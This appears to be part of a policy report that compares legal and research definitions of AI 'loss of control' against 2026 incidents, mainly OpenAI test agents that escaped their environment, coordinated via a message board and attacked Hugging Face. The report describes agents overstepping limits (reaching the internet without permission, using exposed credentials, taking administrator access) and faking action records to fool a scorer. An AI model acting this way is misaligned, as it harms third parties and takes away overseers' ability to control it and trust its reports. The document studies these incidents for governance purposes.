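| Goal-based: people can't reliably achieve their goals | Yes. OpenAI failed to keep its test isolated, and Hugging Face failed to keep its data private | Yes, if the government meant to keep the files private | Yes. Anthropic failed to keep its tests away from real organisations | Yes. OpenAI failed to keep its agents within their restrictions |
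| SB 53: four categories of incident | No, according to the state, though the deception category is arguable | Probably not. There are no known injuries, but nobody has said whether the agent deceived OpenAI | No, according to press reports | No, according to press reports |

The Hawley–Blumenthal list and the goal-based definition cover all four incidents, if the reports about Australia are right. The Safety Report's wording, Apollo's grades and SB 53 probably cover none of them. The EU's wording could be read to include or exclude them.

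### Facts or words?

More facts would settle whether some of these incidents count as loss of control. If Anthropic's models simply attacked the targets that a faulty setup gave them, the failure was mostly in the setup, and it is hard to argue that people couldn't direct the models. If the models noticed that the targets were real and carried on against instructions, the case looks much more like the Hugging Face attack. Even the basic facts of the Australian case are missing.

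More facts would do much less to settle whether the Hugging Face incident counts as loss of control. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI has published a detailed chronology. The definitions still give different answers, partly because of the word "or" in the EU's wording and partly because they treat time differently. From 8 to 19 July, agents were acting outside their environment and OpenAI doesn't seem to have realised it. Most people would say the company wasn't in control of them during those 11 days. But the models were running on OpenAI's computers, so regaining control was fairly easy once somebody noticed. The Safety Report's wording depends on whether control can be regained, while the goal-based definition depends on whether the company's goals are still being met.

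The definitions also leave unclear what has to be out of control. The EU's wording refers to "a model", but a changing group of agents carried out the attack. Each agent's run eventually ended, and a large fraction ended together around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't explain. But the message board remained, and newly launched agents found it and took over unfinished work. OpenAI could have stopped any one agent without stopping the attack. To stop the attack from its own side, it would have had to know about the attack and the message board, and then end the whole test or close the board.

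SB 53's deception category raises both a question of fact and a question of interpretation. The factual question is whether the agents hid anything, and METR found that they did. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked records of the agents' actions, all on a small scale. But in the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The Act covers deception "against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, and lawyers could dispute whether fooling the developer's scorer qualifies.

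Sources also disagree about what the agents knew or wanted, but this matters very little because none of the six tests depends on it, apart from SB 53's deception category. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that agents recognised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined it to help the group. The employee and METR could both be right, since an agent can know that it isn't allowed to do something without wanting to cause damage.

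### What people called the incidents

OpenAI first called the Hugging Face attack a "security incident", in the title of its 21 July disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). By late August it was also calling the attack a failure of alignment. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and OpenAI also called the takeover of the German wiki a case of misalignment. The change matters because "misalignment", unlike "security incident", suggests that something was wrong with the models too and that a better barrier would not have been enough.

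METR calls the attack a "hacking incident" and cites it as an example of a misalignment incident. One of its investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". According to KQED, Hugging Face wrote, before it knew whose agents were responsible, that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting.

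Others have been readier to describe the incidents as a loss of control. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that the models "broke away from human control". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that an earlier California bill could have helped prevent "these sort of loss-of-control incidents". Helen Toner, who runs the research centre CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, was more careful. The Center for American Progress quotes her as calling the attack the most visceral evidence so far of "what losing control of advanced AI could look like", which doesn't imply that anybody lost control in July.

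The clearest official statement came from Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman. Asked about the German wiki in September, he said, "We have seen many losses of control recently," according to The Standard. California's governor has also called the recent hacks loss-of-control incidents. Neither statement is a legal finding, and no regulator appears to have formally classified any of the four incidents as loss of control.

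The OECD's incident monitor labels its entry *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026) an "AI Hazard", the OECD's term for potential harm. The entry covers an article about EU officials' warnings rather than the attack itself. The label also isn't an official classification, since the monitor generates its summaries automatically and states that they don't represent the OECD's official views.

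### Who had to report what

Of the four incidents, only the hijacking of the German wiki is known to have led to a report under an AI incident law, and it is the one that caused no measurable harm. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving the report but wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. No one has said publicly which duty the report was meant to fulfil. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU Code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. There is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in a way nobody intended but does no demonstrable damage.

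There appears to be no public record of an EU incident report on the Hugging Face attack. One possible reason, according to TNW, is that the reporting duty begins once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. That reason doesn't apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market. OpenAI reported that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on a Hugging Face worker and copied rows from a private dataset. These agents ran without the commercial version's safeguards, so OpenAI could argue that they were a different system, though the underlying model was the same.

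California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either, and Mission Local says the same about the German wiki. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation, so an incident can have legal consequences even if it falls outside the reporting rules.

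### Washington and Beijing

The incidents also affected talks between the United States and China, though the two governments have mostly avoided the term "loss of control". In its account of a September summit, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In its own account, the United States announced a communication channel for "SI incidents", with "SI" short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Before the next meeting, an investor quoted by The Straits Times was still asking whether the agreement defined an "incident".

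The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's state news agency reported that Xi Jinping wanted both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The American treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

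Keeping a human involved in a military decision is different from being able to stop an AI system. An officer who approves every target a system recommends is involved in each decision, even if he no longer checks the targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions humans must make.

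The communication channel may not need a definition of loss of control. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese government database, Chinese officials would urgently want to know whose agents they were, whether anyone had ordered the attack and whether anyone could stop it. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, warn that governments may find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. A rule that either side must call when an agent from one of its companies enters the other's systems without permission would cover this case. A rule based on "loss of control" could delay the call while officials argued about whether the incident counted, especially since Tsinghua CISS's definition also covers extremists who use AI to learn about weapons.

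The Center for American Progress instead wants the two governments to agree on a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase from a Chinese state television post. This definition would also need to be precise, because each side has an interest in describing the other's technological lead as a threat.

### Which definitions would have given warning?

The agents had been misbehaving for two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The table uses OpenAI's chronology to show which of the six tests each early event would have met. The results for the EU's wording rest on the assumption that losing one ability is enough.

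| Date | What happened | Tests met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to get internet access that OpenAI had blocked, and fails | Hawley–Blumenthal |
| 13 May | An agent uses a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a file | Hawley–Blumenthal; arguably the EU Code |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team sees some of this | Hawley–Blumenthal, EU Code, goal-based |
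| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to a shared service; staff investigate an alert but advise that the test needn't stop | The same three |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity puts the service out of action, and OpenAI takes it offline | The same three |

The Safety Report's wording, Apollo's grades and SB 53's harm-based categories probably don't cover even the attack itself, so they would have given no warning. SB 53's deception category might have applied earlier if OpenAI had found agents deceiving it, but the company would also have had to accept that the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Apollo's "suspended" loss of control, which applies before any damage, fits the events of June quite well, but someone would have had to predict the damage to grade those events.

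The Hawley–Blumenthal list would have given the earliest warning, but its warning about the failed attempt of 8 May would have been one of a great many. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR report which found that models routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tests.

The event of 26 May would have made a better trigger. Agents had reached the internet from an environment meant to keep them offline, which was rarer and easy to describe, and it happened 43 days before they did so again on 8 July. Acting in May might also have changed what followed. OpenAI says that the research agents that set up the July message board had been trained while an earlier board and unauthorised internet access were available, so they may have learned the behaviour during that training.

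A definition would have helped only if it had required somebody to act. Staff noticed the internet access in May. In June, they traced an alert to agents that were using a shared service as a message board, but still advised that the test could continue. According to OpenAI, even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognised the significance of the message board. A rule that any unauthorised connection stops the test until a senior manager has reviewed it would have taken the decision about whether to continue away from the staff on call. It would also have stopped some harmless tests, including any in which an agent reached the internet only because someone had set the permissions wrongly.
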